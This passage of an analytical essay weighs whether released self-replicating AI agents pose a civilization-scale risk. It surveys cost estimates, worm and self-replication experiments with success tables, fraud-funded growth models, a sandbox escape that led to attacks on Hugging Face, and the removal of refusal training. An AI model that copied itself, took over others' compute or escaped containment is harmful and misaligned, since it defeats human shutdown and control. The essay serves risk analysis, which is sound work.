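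The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives a fuller argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He reasons that brains are biological machines, so other machines can in principle be as intelligent as people. A computer with human learning abilities would surpass people, because it can copy itself, pool what the copies learn and read far faster. Researchers already know how to train systems to pursue goals. An AI smarter than everyone whose goals did not include human well-being could therefore do catastrophic harm. Once the method for building such a system is public, "one or a few genocidal humans" following it would be enough to cause that harm.

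Bengio compares a rogue AI to a nuclear bomb and thinks the AI would be worse. A real nuclear bomb takes huge capital and expertise, and it destroys one city or region. A rogue AI might take much less, and a single one might be enough to destroy civilization. That makes his scenario closer to "moderately easy bio-doom" than to easy nukes, since civilization would survive only if every attempt failed. But his argument is about superintelligent AI, and he wrote that AI was not yet powerful enough to carry out genocidal instructions. The argument therefore doesn't show what would follow from releasing the agents that people can download now.

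Other works each supply one premise of the argument. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) contrasts nuclear fission, which needs rare materials and complex facilities, with AI models, which spread cheaply once somebody publishes their weights. The essay *AI and Cheap Weapons* discusses the harm that AI could help people do. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization in Berkeley, examines how models copy themselves and what that means for shutting them down. The case for the Type-1 view below therefore combines parts of several of these works.

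### Agent releases as a Type-1 vulnerability

The argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone can download a capable model and the harness that turns it into an agent, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. A running agent can copy itself to other machines, and those copies can make more, so one launch may be enough.
3. Once the copies are on many machines with different owners, no single switch turns them off.
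4. A sufficiently capable agent could cause a catastrophe, either directly or by helping someone make a weapon.
5. Among the many people able to launch one, somebody will want a catastrophe or won't care about causing it.
6. Models keep getting more capable and cheaper to run, so more and more people will be able to do this.

Therefore, unless somebody intervenes, releasing an agent will become so destructive and so easy that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, will be enough to make its devastation extremely likely.

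The claim that nobody can recall a released model has good support. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, releasing an open-weight model that people could misuse is generally irreversible, even if someone discovers the risk later. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone adopt it. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), authorities might prevent further spread if only a small group had the weights, though they would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had made another copy. The paper adds that stopping people from using the model could become effectively impossible if the weights were public and the model could run on an unmonitored cluster of computers. Frontier models are small enough that a catastrophically dangerous one very probably could run on such a cluster.

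Air and colleagues had AI models break into vulnerable test servers and set up working copies of themselves, and some of those copies did the same. The models that copied themselves are free to download, as are their harnesses, and anyone can rent the hardware by the hour. Air and colleagues conclude that even "low-resourced actors" may soon be able to launch self-replicating agents. Safety training offers little protection, because anyone with a model's weights can remove it. Once an agent is multiplying beyond its original machine, there is "no single off switch", and defenders have to disable every copy.

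If an agent could copy itself freely and do serious harm wherever it went, one release might take the place of the hundreds of bombers in the easy-nukes world.

Air and colleagues, however, expect criminals and state-aligned groups to launch such agents to gather intelligence, evade sanctions or keep their access to computers they have broken into. These people don't want mass destruction, and they have reasons to limit the damage. Thieves, for example, need banks to keep working.

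The Type-1 view relies on Bostrom's general point about human diversity to argue that some attackers would want ruin. He notes that malicious hackers already show many of the motives he gives his imaginary bombers, including extortion, ideology and curiosity. But he also expects far fewer people to be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack, because hacking does much less damage. Similarly, the more destructive an agent is, the fewer people should be willing to knowingly release it, so it would be a mistake to multiply the number of people who would launch an agent as a prank by the harm from the worst agent imaginable. The exception is someone who launches a very dangerous agent thinking it is harmless.

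*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives a reason to think good luck wouldn't last. It describes a lasting "state of vulnerability", in which people have not lost control of AI but could. The paper treats it as highly improbable that nothing would ever trigger the loss, and advises society to assume that something will. The trigger it describes is a misaligned or malfunctioning AI, so no malicious person is needed. The advice is based partly on the precautionary principle, a rule for acting under uncertainty that can't show how likely the loss is.

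The length of the vulnerable period also matters. Bostrom allows that a vulnerability can close, for example when protection becomes affordable. If it closed within a few years, a small yearly risk would have little time to accumulate.

*AI and Cheap Weapons* predicts that people will be able to use AI to design cheap, highly lethal weapons, and that the AI software involved will keep getting cheaper. Together, these developments would "democratize means of mass destruction" unless governments act first. The essay focuses mostly on weapons that are hard to make mainly because they require expertise. Cyberattacks require almost nothing but expertise, and the author expects them to work best against old systems that run essential services and haven't been kept up to date.

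Most of that essay treats AI as an adviser or designer. It gives good support to the claim that a capable model is dangerous in the wrong hands, but less to the claim that somebody could cause a catastrophe by launching an agent and walking away. An agent that designed a weapon would still need people to build it, unless robots could.

The Type-1 view is therefore weakest on the prospect of devastation. *The Closing Window* accepts that some systems might spread widely without being capable of large-scale damage. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) criticizes AI safety researchers for describing loss of control mostly in vague and theoretical terms, and offers military agents as a possible cause of catastrophe. If states are the actors with the means and incentive to cause such harm, the danger is closer to Type-2a than to easy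 nukes.

### Released agents as containable malware

The reply from the malware view also has several steps:

1. An agent can act only while its model is running, and capable models need powerful hardware.
2. Few of the computers that an agent could break into have such hardware, and the owners are likely to notice if something else is using it.
3. Copying a large model means moving a great deal of data, which leaves traces.
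4. Defenders can use the same models as attackers, and often better ones, to find weaknesses and repair them.
5. Self-copying programs have existed for decades. They have done expensive damage but have come nowhere near devastating civilization.

Therefore, society can contain a released agent as it contains other malware, and such an agent has little in common with a bomb that anyone can make at home.

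Security specialists raised several of these points when Palisade published its experiment. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who thought the result was probably a first. But O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look far less frightening on a company network with even a medium level of monitoring. He said that sending 100 gigabytes through such a network for every new machine would make a skilled attacker very easy to notice.

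Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports a similar reaction from an expert named Watkins. Watkins said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm (a program that spreads by itself), and that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos would need too many resources to replicate. Watkins was more worried about attackers using agents to speed up the kinds of attacks they already carry out.

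Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets lacked the defences of a real network, and few servers on the internet have suitable processors. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both suitable and vulnerable. They are less confident that defenders would notice, because organizations that work with AI move large models around all the time and another transfer may look routine. They also tested models much smaller than the largest commercial ones, which weakens Watkins's objection.

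The objection remains because size involves a trade-off. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) points out that most people who run a model on their own hardware can manage only a small open-weight one, typically less powerful than the leading closed models. If this continues, the models that can spread most easily will also be the least able to do great harm, whereas the Type-1 view requires a single model that can do both. Small models keep improving, so the trade-off may matter less each year, but the defenders' models are improving too.

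On the malware view, defenders don't have to prevent all copying. Suppose each copy of an agent makes R further copies, on average, before somebody removes it. If R is below one, the outbreak eventually dies out, and a single release produces 1/(1 − R) copies in total, on average. That is two copies if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9, so an agent can copy itself quite often and still be a minor nuisance. If R is above one, the population can grow until it runs out of suitable machines or defenders bring R back down.

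Better AI may help defenders keep R low. *Root Cause* notes that an agent can spread by hacking only if it can find and exploit software flaws, and predicts that people will use models with this ability to strengthen the systems such an agent would attack. Although the best models have gained this ability since the essay was written, its argument about defence still stands. The essay also describes internet-wide worms as common until the 2010s, which gives some reason to think that defences against self-copying programs can improve.

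The evidence on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more is mixed. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, earlier forms of machine learning helped defenders spot unusual activity, whereas autonomous agents seem mainly to help attackers. The same agents could also make security tests affordable for organizations that can't pay for them today. But even if a test finds a flaw and the software company releases a fix within days, customers can take months to install it, and an attacker needs to find only one who hasn't.

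Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, estimates that ordinary break-ins cost the world trillions of dollars a year and still calls the problem "largely manageable". That judgment covers only one of the four kinds of activity Sourbut describes, so it isn't a general endorsement of the malware view. AI agents have already done two of the four: breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of their own containment. The other two, full escape and infiltration by an AI insider, are still hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be close.

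Another doubt is whether technology is making individuals more dangerous at all. The economist Robin Hanson raised it in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper. He wrote that many people in the technology world were warning that guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking and financial crashes let ever smaller groups do ever more damage, but that he had yet to see anyone produce a data series showing this for any of these threats.

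Hanson added two supporting quotations. In 2012, the writer Kevin Kelly claimed that a person working alone could kill no more people than 200 or 2,000 years earlier. The researcher Anders Sandberg had plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but the AK-47 rifle and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

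The lack of a trend is good evidence against the claim that mass destruction has been getting steadily easier. It is weaker evidence against a black ball, which would arrive suddenly. In the easy-nukes world, a graph of individual destructiveness would have been flat until someone set off the first bomb. Cost per weapon can also mislead. A reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves don't pay what a weapon cost to build. Similarly, people who download a model, usually with the developer's permission, don't pay what it cost to train.

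Hanson also doubted that extreme scenarios are a sound basis for policy. Lawyers warn that "bad cases make bad law", and unlikely disasters that call for more government are hard to weigh against unlikely disasters that call for less. He thought existing institutions handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and gave the response to fears about nanotechnology as an example. This is an objection to Bostrom's remedies, so it would still apply if agents turned out to be very dangerous.

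Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a broader case for the malware view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society as fast as people and institutions can adopt it, and they think people can keep it under control. A model often lacks the information needed to identify a harmful request, because the same persuasive email could be marketing or fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore place most defences outside the model, for example in email filters and in the security of the systems that attackers target. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict the spread of capable models, because they consider such restrictions hard to enforce and likely to concentrate power in a few companies.

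This approach works best where somebody already guards the target and harm arrives slowly enough for people to adapt. It is less reassuring when systems are neglected or when an agent spreads faster than their owners can respond.

### Ordinary releases and accidents

On the ordinary-release view, both of the others pay too much attention to attackers:

1. Agents save time and earn money, so a great many people and companies want to run them with little supervision.
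2. Owners receive the benefits, while other people bear much of the harm.
3. Some owners will lose track of their agents, give them too much freedom or misjudge what they can do.
4. Agents can interfere with one another, repeat the same mistake in many places or spread, so harms that are small one by one can become large together.
5. Police who look for people with destructive intentions would miss nearly all of these owners.

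Therefore the danger is real, but it resembles pollution or an industrial accident more than terrorism.

Furze (2026), in *Rogue AI*, gives the very small example of somebody's AI assistant bumping an Australian gym-goer off a waitlist. A much more serious example came in July 2026, when OpenAI relaxed some of its models' safeguards for a cybersecurity test and relied on an isolated environment to keep them off the internet. The isolation failed, and agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Furze argues that such events are worrying precisely because the AI had not gone rogue. The assistant's owner presumably wanted a place at the gym, and OpenAI wanted a test result.

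*We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* argues that when individuals and organizations build powerful systems from open models, the global risk of losing control is at least as severe as the risk inside big laboratories and far harder to reduce. It says that no workable plan for preventing this loss of control exists. Bengio's scenario of genocidal humans belongs to the Type-1 view, but he also expects trouble from ordinary competition. Companies competing for market share and armed forces preparing for cyberwar may find that their AI works better with more autonomy, and so give it more.

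Bostrom distinguishes Type-2b dangers, such as global warming, from Type-1 dangers, such as easy nukes, by how many people it takes to cause the harm. Global warming is a problem only because a large share of people drive cars or cut down trees, whereas with easy nukes a tiny fraction is enough. If only one person in a million ever let an agent run uncontrolled, there would be about 8,000 releases worldwide. The danger from agents is Type-2b if it would mostly disappear at that number, and Type-1 or close to it if those releases could still devastate civilization.

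Accidents are harder to classify, because Bostrom's Type-0 is narrower than the everyday idea of an accident. It covers only accidents caused by bad luck, where even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. If a company launches an AI before it is safe because a more reckless competitor would otherwise take the lead, Bostrom puts the case under Type-2a, and he gives a race to superintelligence as an example.

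Apart from its limited harm, the Hugging Face attack is not a good example of Type-0 either, because the risk was not hidden. OpenAI was testing how well the models could attack and had isolated them for that reason. A better example would be an agent that passed every reasonable check and then proved to have a dangerous flaw that nobody had thought to look for.

Some writers prefer a comparison with invasive species. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) proposes it as a way to understand the risks of an AI escape, which the Hugging Face attack suggested could happen soon. TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports a study's warning that AI systems that can evolve could adapt and reproduce faster than any biological species and escape human control entirely.

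Unlike pollution, an introduced species can keep spreading without further help after a single careless release, whatever the motive. People have usually moved species for ordinary reasons, such as farming, gardening or sport, or carried them by accident in cargo. Settlers took rabbits to Australia for food and hunting, and the rabbits then spread across the continent.

An agent like that would not fit neatly into any of Bostrom's categories. In Type-0, which Bostrom calls the limiting case of Type-1, devastation requires no ill-intentioned people. Type-0 would describe the first release well if nobody could have foreseen the result. If people continued to release such agents for profit after the danger was well known, their incentives would be the problem, as in Type-2b. But each release could do far more than the slight damage that Type-2b assumes.

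The comparison is also partly reassuring, because most species that people bring to a new place die out or do little harm. An agent also needs hardware that somebody owns and that costs money to run, whereas a rabbit can eat grass almost anywhere.

Programs also do not evolve just because they multiply. Natural selection requires differences that offspring can inherit, and exact copies of a model have none. Agents could acquire such differences by switching to other models or by editing their own instructions, as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun allowed it to do. TechRadar's headline that Darwinian evolution is inevitable for autonomous systems is too strong, because some of them cannot change what they pass on to their copies.

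On the ordinary-release view, harms are unlikely to reach Bostrom's threshold if they simply add up. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so a fall of more than half, lasting more than a decade, would mean losing over $50 trillion every year. If a billion people each ran one agent, the average agent would have to destroy more than $50,000 of output a year. Losing a place at the gym costs far less than that. To cause devastation, the harms would have to reinforce one another, for instance if millions of agents shared a model and a flaw in it made them all fail at once.

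### Where the views part on the facts

The views sometimes concern different agents, so someone could accept the malware view of today's open models and the Type-1 view of models five years from now. For any given model, though, the disagreement is about a few questions that people can answer by measurement or at least by estimate.

One question is how much it costs to keep a useful agent running after its owner has left. Downloading the software is free, so the price of hardware matters more, as does whether the agent could earn or steal enough to pay for it. People who hold the malware view expect this expense to stop most agents. A related question is how much skill someone without special training would need to release an agent against ordinary, defended computers.

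It is also unclear whether R, the average number of further copies that each copy makes, would stay above one against real defences. That depends on how many suitable machines an agent can reach, how quickly their owners notice, and whether the companies that rent out computing power and models cooperate. Success at copying in a laboratory reflects only some of these factors.

The views also differ on how much harm one release could do. The Type-1 view holds only if a model can be both small enough to spread and capable enough to cause a catastrophe, probably one that reaches beyond computers. On the malware view, any model small enough to spread will be too weak to cause a catastrophe, at least while defenders have better models.

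The last question is who would launch agents and whether they would know what they were doing. Watching for suspicious people might help if the danger comes mainly from a few who want destruction, but there may be nobody suspicious to watch if it comes from millions of owners with ordinary motives.

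## Does releasing an agent cost almost nothing?

Anyone can download a capable model and a harness for free, so releasing an agent may look as cheap as building Bostrom's bomb of glass, metal and a battery. But building the bomb is the only expense, since nothing is left to maintain after it explodes, whereas an agent has to be kept running. An agent may also be able to copy itself, while a bomb can't make more bombs.

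Launching an agent usually costs almost nothing, since it means starting the software on a suitable computer. Keeping it running and growing to many copies can be expensive, because every copy uses compute for each hour it works.

### The rent on one agent

Most large AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Someone who owns a good gaming computer can launch a small model for the price of the electricity, and anyone else can rent a GPU by the hour. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists median prices for November 2026 of $1.94 an hour for an A100, an older data-centre chip, and $0.48 for an RTX 4090, a gaming card. An hour's rent costs far less than the $100,000 of made-to-order DNA used in the horsepox experiment, but an agent on a rented GPU runs only as long as someone keeps paying.

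At the index's prices, with 730 hours in a month, running continuously would cost:

| Hardware | Per hour | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | $0.48 | $350 | $4,200 |
| One A100 | $1.94 | $1,416 | $17,000 |
| One H100 | $3.92 | $2,862 | $34,300 |
| Eight H100s | $31.36 | $22,900 | $275,000 |

The model determines which row applies. Air and colleagues note that smaller models fit on consumer GPUs, while the most capable ones may need specialized infrastructure. Several agents can share one GPU, which lowers the cost of each but slows them down.

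Suppose somebody launches an agent on one legitimately rented A100, gives it $1,000 and leaves. If the agent earns nothing, it stops after 21 days. To keep running indefinitely, it must earn about $47 a day. If it spends half its time finding customers, managing accounts and recovering from mistakes, it must earn $3.88 per hour of paid work. Storage and other charges would add to this. The A100 with more memory could also cost more than the index price, which combines two versions of the card.

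The agent's future depends heavily on small differences in income. If it earns 80 percent of its rent, it loses $283 a month and the $1,000 lasts three and a half months. If it earns 150 percent, it saves $708 a month and after two months can pay the first month's rent for a copy. If every copy did equally well, the population would double every two months.

An agent that can write software could still struggle to earn $47 a day. Milkweed's *Compute as People* roughly estimates that half an hour on an H100 can replace an hour of expert labour on tasks that models can already do. At November's price, that half hour costs less than $2. Customers can rent the same GPU and download the same model, so they have little reason to pay an anonymous agent much more than the GPU's rent. The agent would also be competing with companies that have bank accounts, reputations and better models, so it would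 need some advantage over them or a willingness to break the law.

The person who launches an agent could also pay in advance. A year on an A100 costs about as much as a modest car, whereas Aum Shinrikyo spent millions. The cost of running one small agent would therefore not stop someone who was determined to cause destruction and didn't expect a profit. Cost would matter much more to someone who wanted to run thousands of agents or a very large model.

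### Running on stolen compute

An agent that uses other people's computers without permission doesn't have to pay for computing. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an agent could spread in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm around an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. They released it on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller devices.

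The researchers ran 15 trials of seven days each, and no human helped the worm. On average, the worm gained control of 23.1 machines, or 70 percent of the network, and put working copies of itself on 20.4. These copies made further copies, in some trials for seven generations.

Guan and colleagues conclude that the attacker's marginal cost, the cost of infecting one more machine, is zero. When the worm takes over a machine with a suitable GPU, it can run its model there, and copies on weaker machines send their queries to that GPU. The attacker pays to build and launch the worm, and after that the victims pay for the hardware and electricity.

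Because the compute is free, the attacker also pays nothing to retry after a failure. In *Import AI 467*, Clark puts the worm's chance of getting from a target to a working copy at about 37 percent per attempt. At that rate, five independent attempts would succeed at least once 90 percent of the time, though real attempts are rarely independent.

The main trials are better evidence that the worm could spread than that it could support itself. Guan and colleagues had only 30 GPUs and wanted to run several trials at once, so they used those GPUs as a shared pool to answer all the worm's model queries. Five of the 33 machines stood for computers with GPUs. When the worm took over one of these, it launched extra copies as if it had gained compute, but it didn't have to run the model there. The researchers tested that step separately on real GPUs, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They acknowledge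 that a worm starting with a single GPU might have spread more slowly.

The network was also much easier to attack than most real ones. The researchers had put at least one weakness in every machine, and every machine could reach every other. There was no antivirus software or active firewall, and nobody was trying to stop the worm. But the researchers deliberately gave it no way to hide. A criminal might add one, so the results don't set an upper limit on what a worm of this kind could do.

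The worm took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of model queries. The number of infected machines rose roughly in a straight line at first and then levelled off. If each new copy had sped up the spread, the curve should have steepened. A network of 33 machines may be too small to show this, but the trials are not evidence of explosive growth.

Even when an extra copy of the worm costs nothing, the supply of machines that can run it is also limited. In these trials, 15 percent of the machines counted as having a GPU, and many office networks have none that could run the model. Once the worm has used the suitable machines within reach, further copies have to share them, and each one gets slower.

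### Earning enough to grow

A population of agents could also grow by earning money and buying compute. METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI systems, examined this possibility early. Its paper *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) warned that copies outside human control might spend money to increase their numbers, run faster and improve themselves.

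In November 2024, METR published a fuller account in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*. In its scenario, someone releases or steals a model's weights, and agents running the model earn money and spend it on compute for more agents, which earn more money. METR found no decisive barrier to the agents multiplying until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. This conclusion does not assume that the agents could outcompete human businesses or rent compute from large, law-abiding cloud companies.

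METR's main example of income was business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier and ask for a payment. METR estimated that agents would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they captured 5 percent of this market.

That estimate depends on the size of the market. *Small models, big threats* (2026) puts losses from this fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023, and 5 percent of that is $145 million. If the agents spent all of it on renting H100s at November 2026 prices, they could run about 4,200 for a year. By Milkweed's estimate, those GPUs could do the work of roughly 35,000 full-time experts, though only on tasks that models already do well. That would be a large criminal organization, which supports the lower end of METR's range. Renting enough GPUs to do the work of a million people would cost about $4.1 billion a year, more than the total losses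 from this fraud in 2023. To reach that scale, the agents would need other sources of income, cheaper compute or much more efficient models.

The model also assumes that agents can keep taking money from people who are trying to stop them. Established criminals would compete with them, and banks would look for the payments. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth and an understanding of adversaries. The report doesn't revise the income estimates, but a long-running fraud needs all three skills. The 5 percent share therefore looks optimistic for the agents of mid-2026, though better models could change that.

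The later *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an independent variation on a well-known forecast, describes a scenario in which this kind of growth produces about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026, with 70 percent of them devoted to earning money. Many start with funds from the people who launched them. Renting one A100 for each AI would cost $142 million a month in total. No population of that size is publicly known.

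A newer model concentrates on whether a population grows or dies out. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, adapted an equation that biologists use for animal populations. If A is the number of active agents, then

τ × dA/dt = A × (κq − μ)

where τ is the length of one attempt to add agents, q is the chance that an agent's attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the same period. An agent counts as lost if defenders remove it, but also if it runs out of money for compute. The population grows only if κq is greater than μ. This is the same condition as R above one, since the average agent adds κq/μ others before it is lost.

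In this version, the size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows. It does if agents work together and larger groups are more likely to succeed. Suppose the population loses 10 percent of its agents each week, and a successful joint attempt increases the population by half. The group then needs a 20 percent chance of success each week to break even. Ten agents with a 5 percent chance would die out, while a thousand of the same agents with a 30 percent chance would multiply. Biologists say that a population with such a threshold has a strong Allee effect.

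If agents do have such a threshold, the relevant launch cost may be the price of a whole starting population. A thousand agents on separate A100s would cost $1.4 million for the first month, which a rich organization could pay but most individuals could not. The numbers in this example are invented, and Crawley and Tanaka present their equation as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. They also make two assumptions that favour growth: that compute does not become scarce as the population grows, and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one.

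### Does compute play the part of plutonium?

Compute is an agent's closest equivalent to the plutonium or enriched uranium in a real nuclear bomb, but it is far more common, and people buy and sell it openly for ordinary work.

Guan and colleagues estimate that NVIDIA, the leading maker of data-centre GPUs, shipped 15 to 20 million of them in four years. They divided the company's data-centre revenue, about $472 billion, by typical prices of $25,000 to $40,000 per chip. The estimate is rough, partly because the revenue includes networking equipment. Most of these GPUs could run the worm's model on their own.

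Far fewer of these chips are within an agent's reach. Many are in data centres whose owners rent them out and so have good reason to notice unpaid use. To illustrate, if only one in a thousand of 15 million chips were poorly guarded and reachable, an agent could still find 15,000. Renting that many A100s would cost about $255 million a year. Even that small a share could support a sizeable population of agents, whereas thieves have no comparable supply of plutonium.

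Crawley and Tanaka cite cryptojacking, in which hackers use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent. It shows that criminals can use stolen computing time. But mining can use small amounts of computing power on many ordinary machines, while a capable model needs a lot of fast memory in one place.

An attacker with enough plutonium for a bomb can store it for years, but an agent needs compute continuously, and whoever supplies it can cut it off. Scarce compute therefore does little to prevent an agent's release, but it can limit how long the agent lasts and how many copies can run.

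Renting the best GPUs has become more expensive. In Sarı's index, the median rent for GPUs released since 2024 rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of models on offer changed during that time. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60, and for older ones it fell. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40 percent rise in H100 rents in 2026 and a rush for GPUs as demand for AI grew. In early November, only 30 percent of the index's H100 listings and 10 to 15 percent of those for two of the newest chips were marked as available. A population of agents trying to grow to a million by renting GPUs would have to outbid many other customers.

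Better AI could push GPU rents up further. Clark reports an argument by the writer and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a GPU's price depends on how much its user can earn with it. If an H100 could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, it should rent for more than $250,000 a year, about 15 times the market price when Patel wrote. An agent's rent would then rise with its earning power, so being more capable would not help it support itself unless it could earn more from a GPU than other users did. Patel expects this to be temporary, because robots could eventually make chips much more cheaply. Higher rents would not stop an agent that steals its compute, though they would give owners more reason to guard it.

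But a given task needs less and less hardware, which lowers the cost. Guan and colleagues found that a better harness made up for much of the weakness of models that run on one GPU, which researchers had dismissed as too weak to spread by themselves. They also cite an experiment in which eight hours of H100 time, about $31 at November's prices, improved a mid-sized model's performance by more than 40 percent.

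The comparison with plutonium is weakest here, because nobody knows of a minimum requirement for a harmful agent like the minimum amount of fissile material a nuclear bomb needs, which better design can reduce only so far. According to *Small models, big threats*, many proposals for managing AI risk depend on controlling access to compute, and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips partly to prevent misuse of models that need them. Such controls can slow people who want to run the largest models, but they have little effect on an agent that fits on a gaming graphics card.

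## How much skill does a release need?

Cheap hardware is useful only to people who know how to use it. An inventive science student could build the bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment, but an agent has to keep making decisions after someone launches it. The skill those decisions require depends on whether the agent only has to run, has to survive without an owner, or has to do serious harm. The model can supply some of that skill, so the person releasing the agent needs less.

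### Starting, surviving and doing harm

To start an agent, a person installs a model and a harness on a suitable computer and types an instruction. Other people have already done the difficult work. The harness Prime Agent has had over three times as many downloads as there are people who, by Righetti's estimate, could engineer a virus as complex as influenza without AI help. The comparison is loose because one person can download a harness several times, but starting an agent is clearly a common skill. The operator of the agent MJ Rathbun did little after setting it up.

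Using a closed model is easier still, because the company supplies the hardware. An agent that no provider can switch off needs an open-weight model, and running one takes either a little more technical knowledge or a chatbot that explains the steps.

Surviving after launch is much harder than launching, because the agent has to find new compute when its first machine disappears, repair software that breaks and avoid people who want to remove it. The person who launched it can't supply the skill for this, because an agent that still depends on its owner's help has not really been released. Any judgement it needs after launch has to come from the model, or from tools and instructions that somebody prepared in advance.

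Serious harm usually takes knowledge of the target as well. A nuclear bomb works the same way in any city, whereas an agent that attacked a bank or a power company would have to deal with that organization's own software, staff and safeguards. An expert could put some of this knowledge into the agent's instructions. Anyone else would depend on the knowledge in the model, so more people would be able to do serious harm as downloadable models improved.

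### Testing self-replication

The first tests of these abilities covered separate parts of the job. RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, divided self-replication into obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a success rate above 50 percent on 15 of RepliBench's 20 groups of tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of ten tries succeeded. That standard is generous, since a model that solves a task on only 7 percent of independent attempts would meet it. RepliBench also scored each part separately, so its results don't show whether a model would complete all of them in a row.

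Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the whole copying process but gave the agent direct access to the second computer. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, made a working copy of itself in 70 percent of attempts. Copying was evidently not a great obstacle once the agent had a machine to copy itself to, but the experiment did not establish whether it could get one without help.

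Palisade's experiment of May 2026 put the two halves together. The agent received a single instruction to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model and harness there. An attempt counted as a success only if the new copy answered queries. These were the results, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

| Model | Weights | Runs | Working copies | Success rate |
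|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 | 16 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Closed | 85 | 0 | 0% |
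| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 36 | 12 | 33% |

The best open model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran on one rented A100. It took control of the server in 28 of 48 runs (58 percent), and 16 of those 28 break-ins (57 percent) led to a working copy. Pan and colleagues found a rate not far above that, 70 percent, for copying alone. Qwen's overall success rate was 33 percent, but with only 48 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22 to 47 percent.

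Counting refusals as failures would lower some of these figures a lot. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 runs, so it succeeded in only 7 percent of all runs. But a person with the weights can remove a model's refusal training, so the figure that excludes refusals is a better guide to what a determined user could get from it.

The closed models, Claude and GPT, could not copy themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights on their own systems. Their task was to break into the server and install Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81 percent for Opus 4.6 is therefore how often it installed Qwen, not how often it replicated itself. Each success left behind a weaker model, which would have had to make the next copy. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how well open ones might do as they catch up. For that purpose, the important result is the rise from 6 to 81 percent in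 nine months.

The researchers also tested whether copies could make more copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada, with three targets in the United States, Finland and India, each with a different security flaw. The original copied itself to the first target, that copy attacked the second, and the next attacked the third. The chain of three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes from one prompt, with no human help. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the test.

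This demonstration gives no success rate, but repeated trials with Qwen3.5-122B do. Leaving out refusals, the model succeeded in 19 percent of runs against the first target, 9 percent against the second and 6 percent at the third stage. If each copy had only one attempt, a chain of three would succeed about once in a thousand tries. If each could keep trying until it succeeded, the whole chain would take about 32 attempts on average, or roughly a day at 30 to 60 minutes per attempt. An unreliable agent can therefore get quite far if its attempts are independent and nobody reacts to the failures.

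### Easy targets

The servers in the experiment were much easier to attack than most real ones. Each ran a web application with one simple flaw that the researchers had planted. No firewall or monitoring software interfered, and the applications exposed login details that real ones rarely reveal. The instruction named the target, so the agent didn't have to search the internet for a vulnerable machine. Every target also had a GPU able to run the model.

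Some features of the experiment put the agents at a disadvantage. Air and colleagues did not train any model for the task or build a special harness for the open ones. After the break-in, agents usually failed because the model ran out of working memory or transfers took too long, and better software might fix both problems. The models were also several generations old by December 2026.

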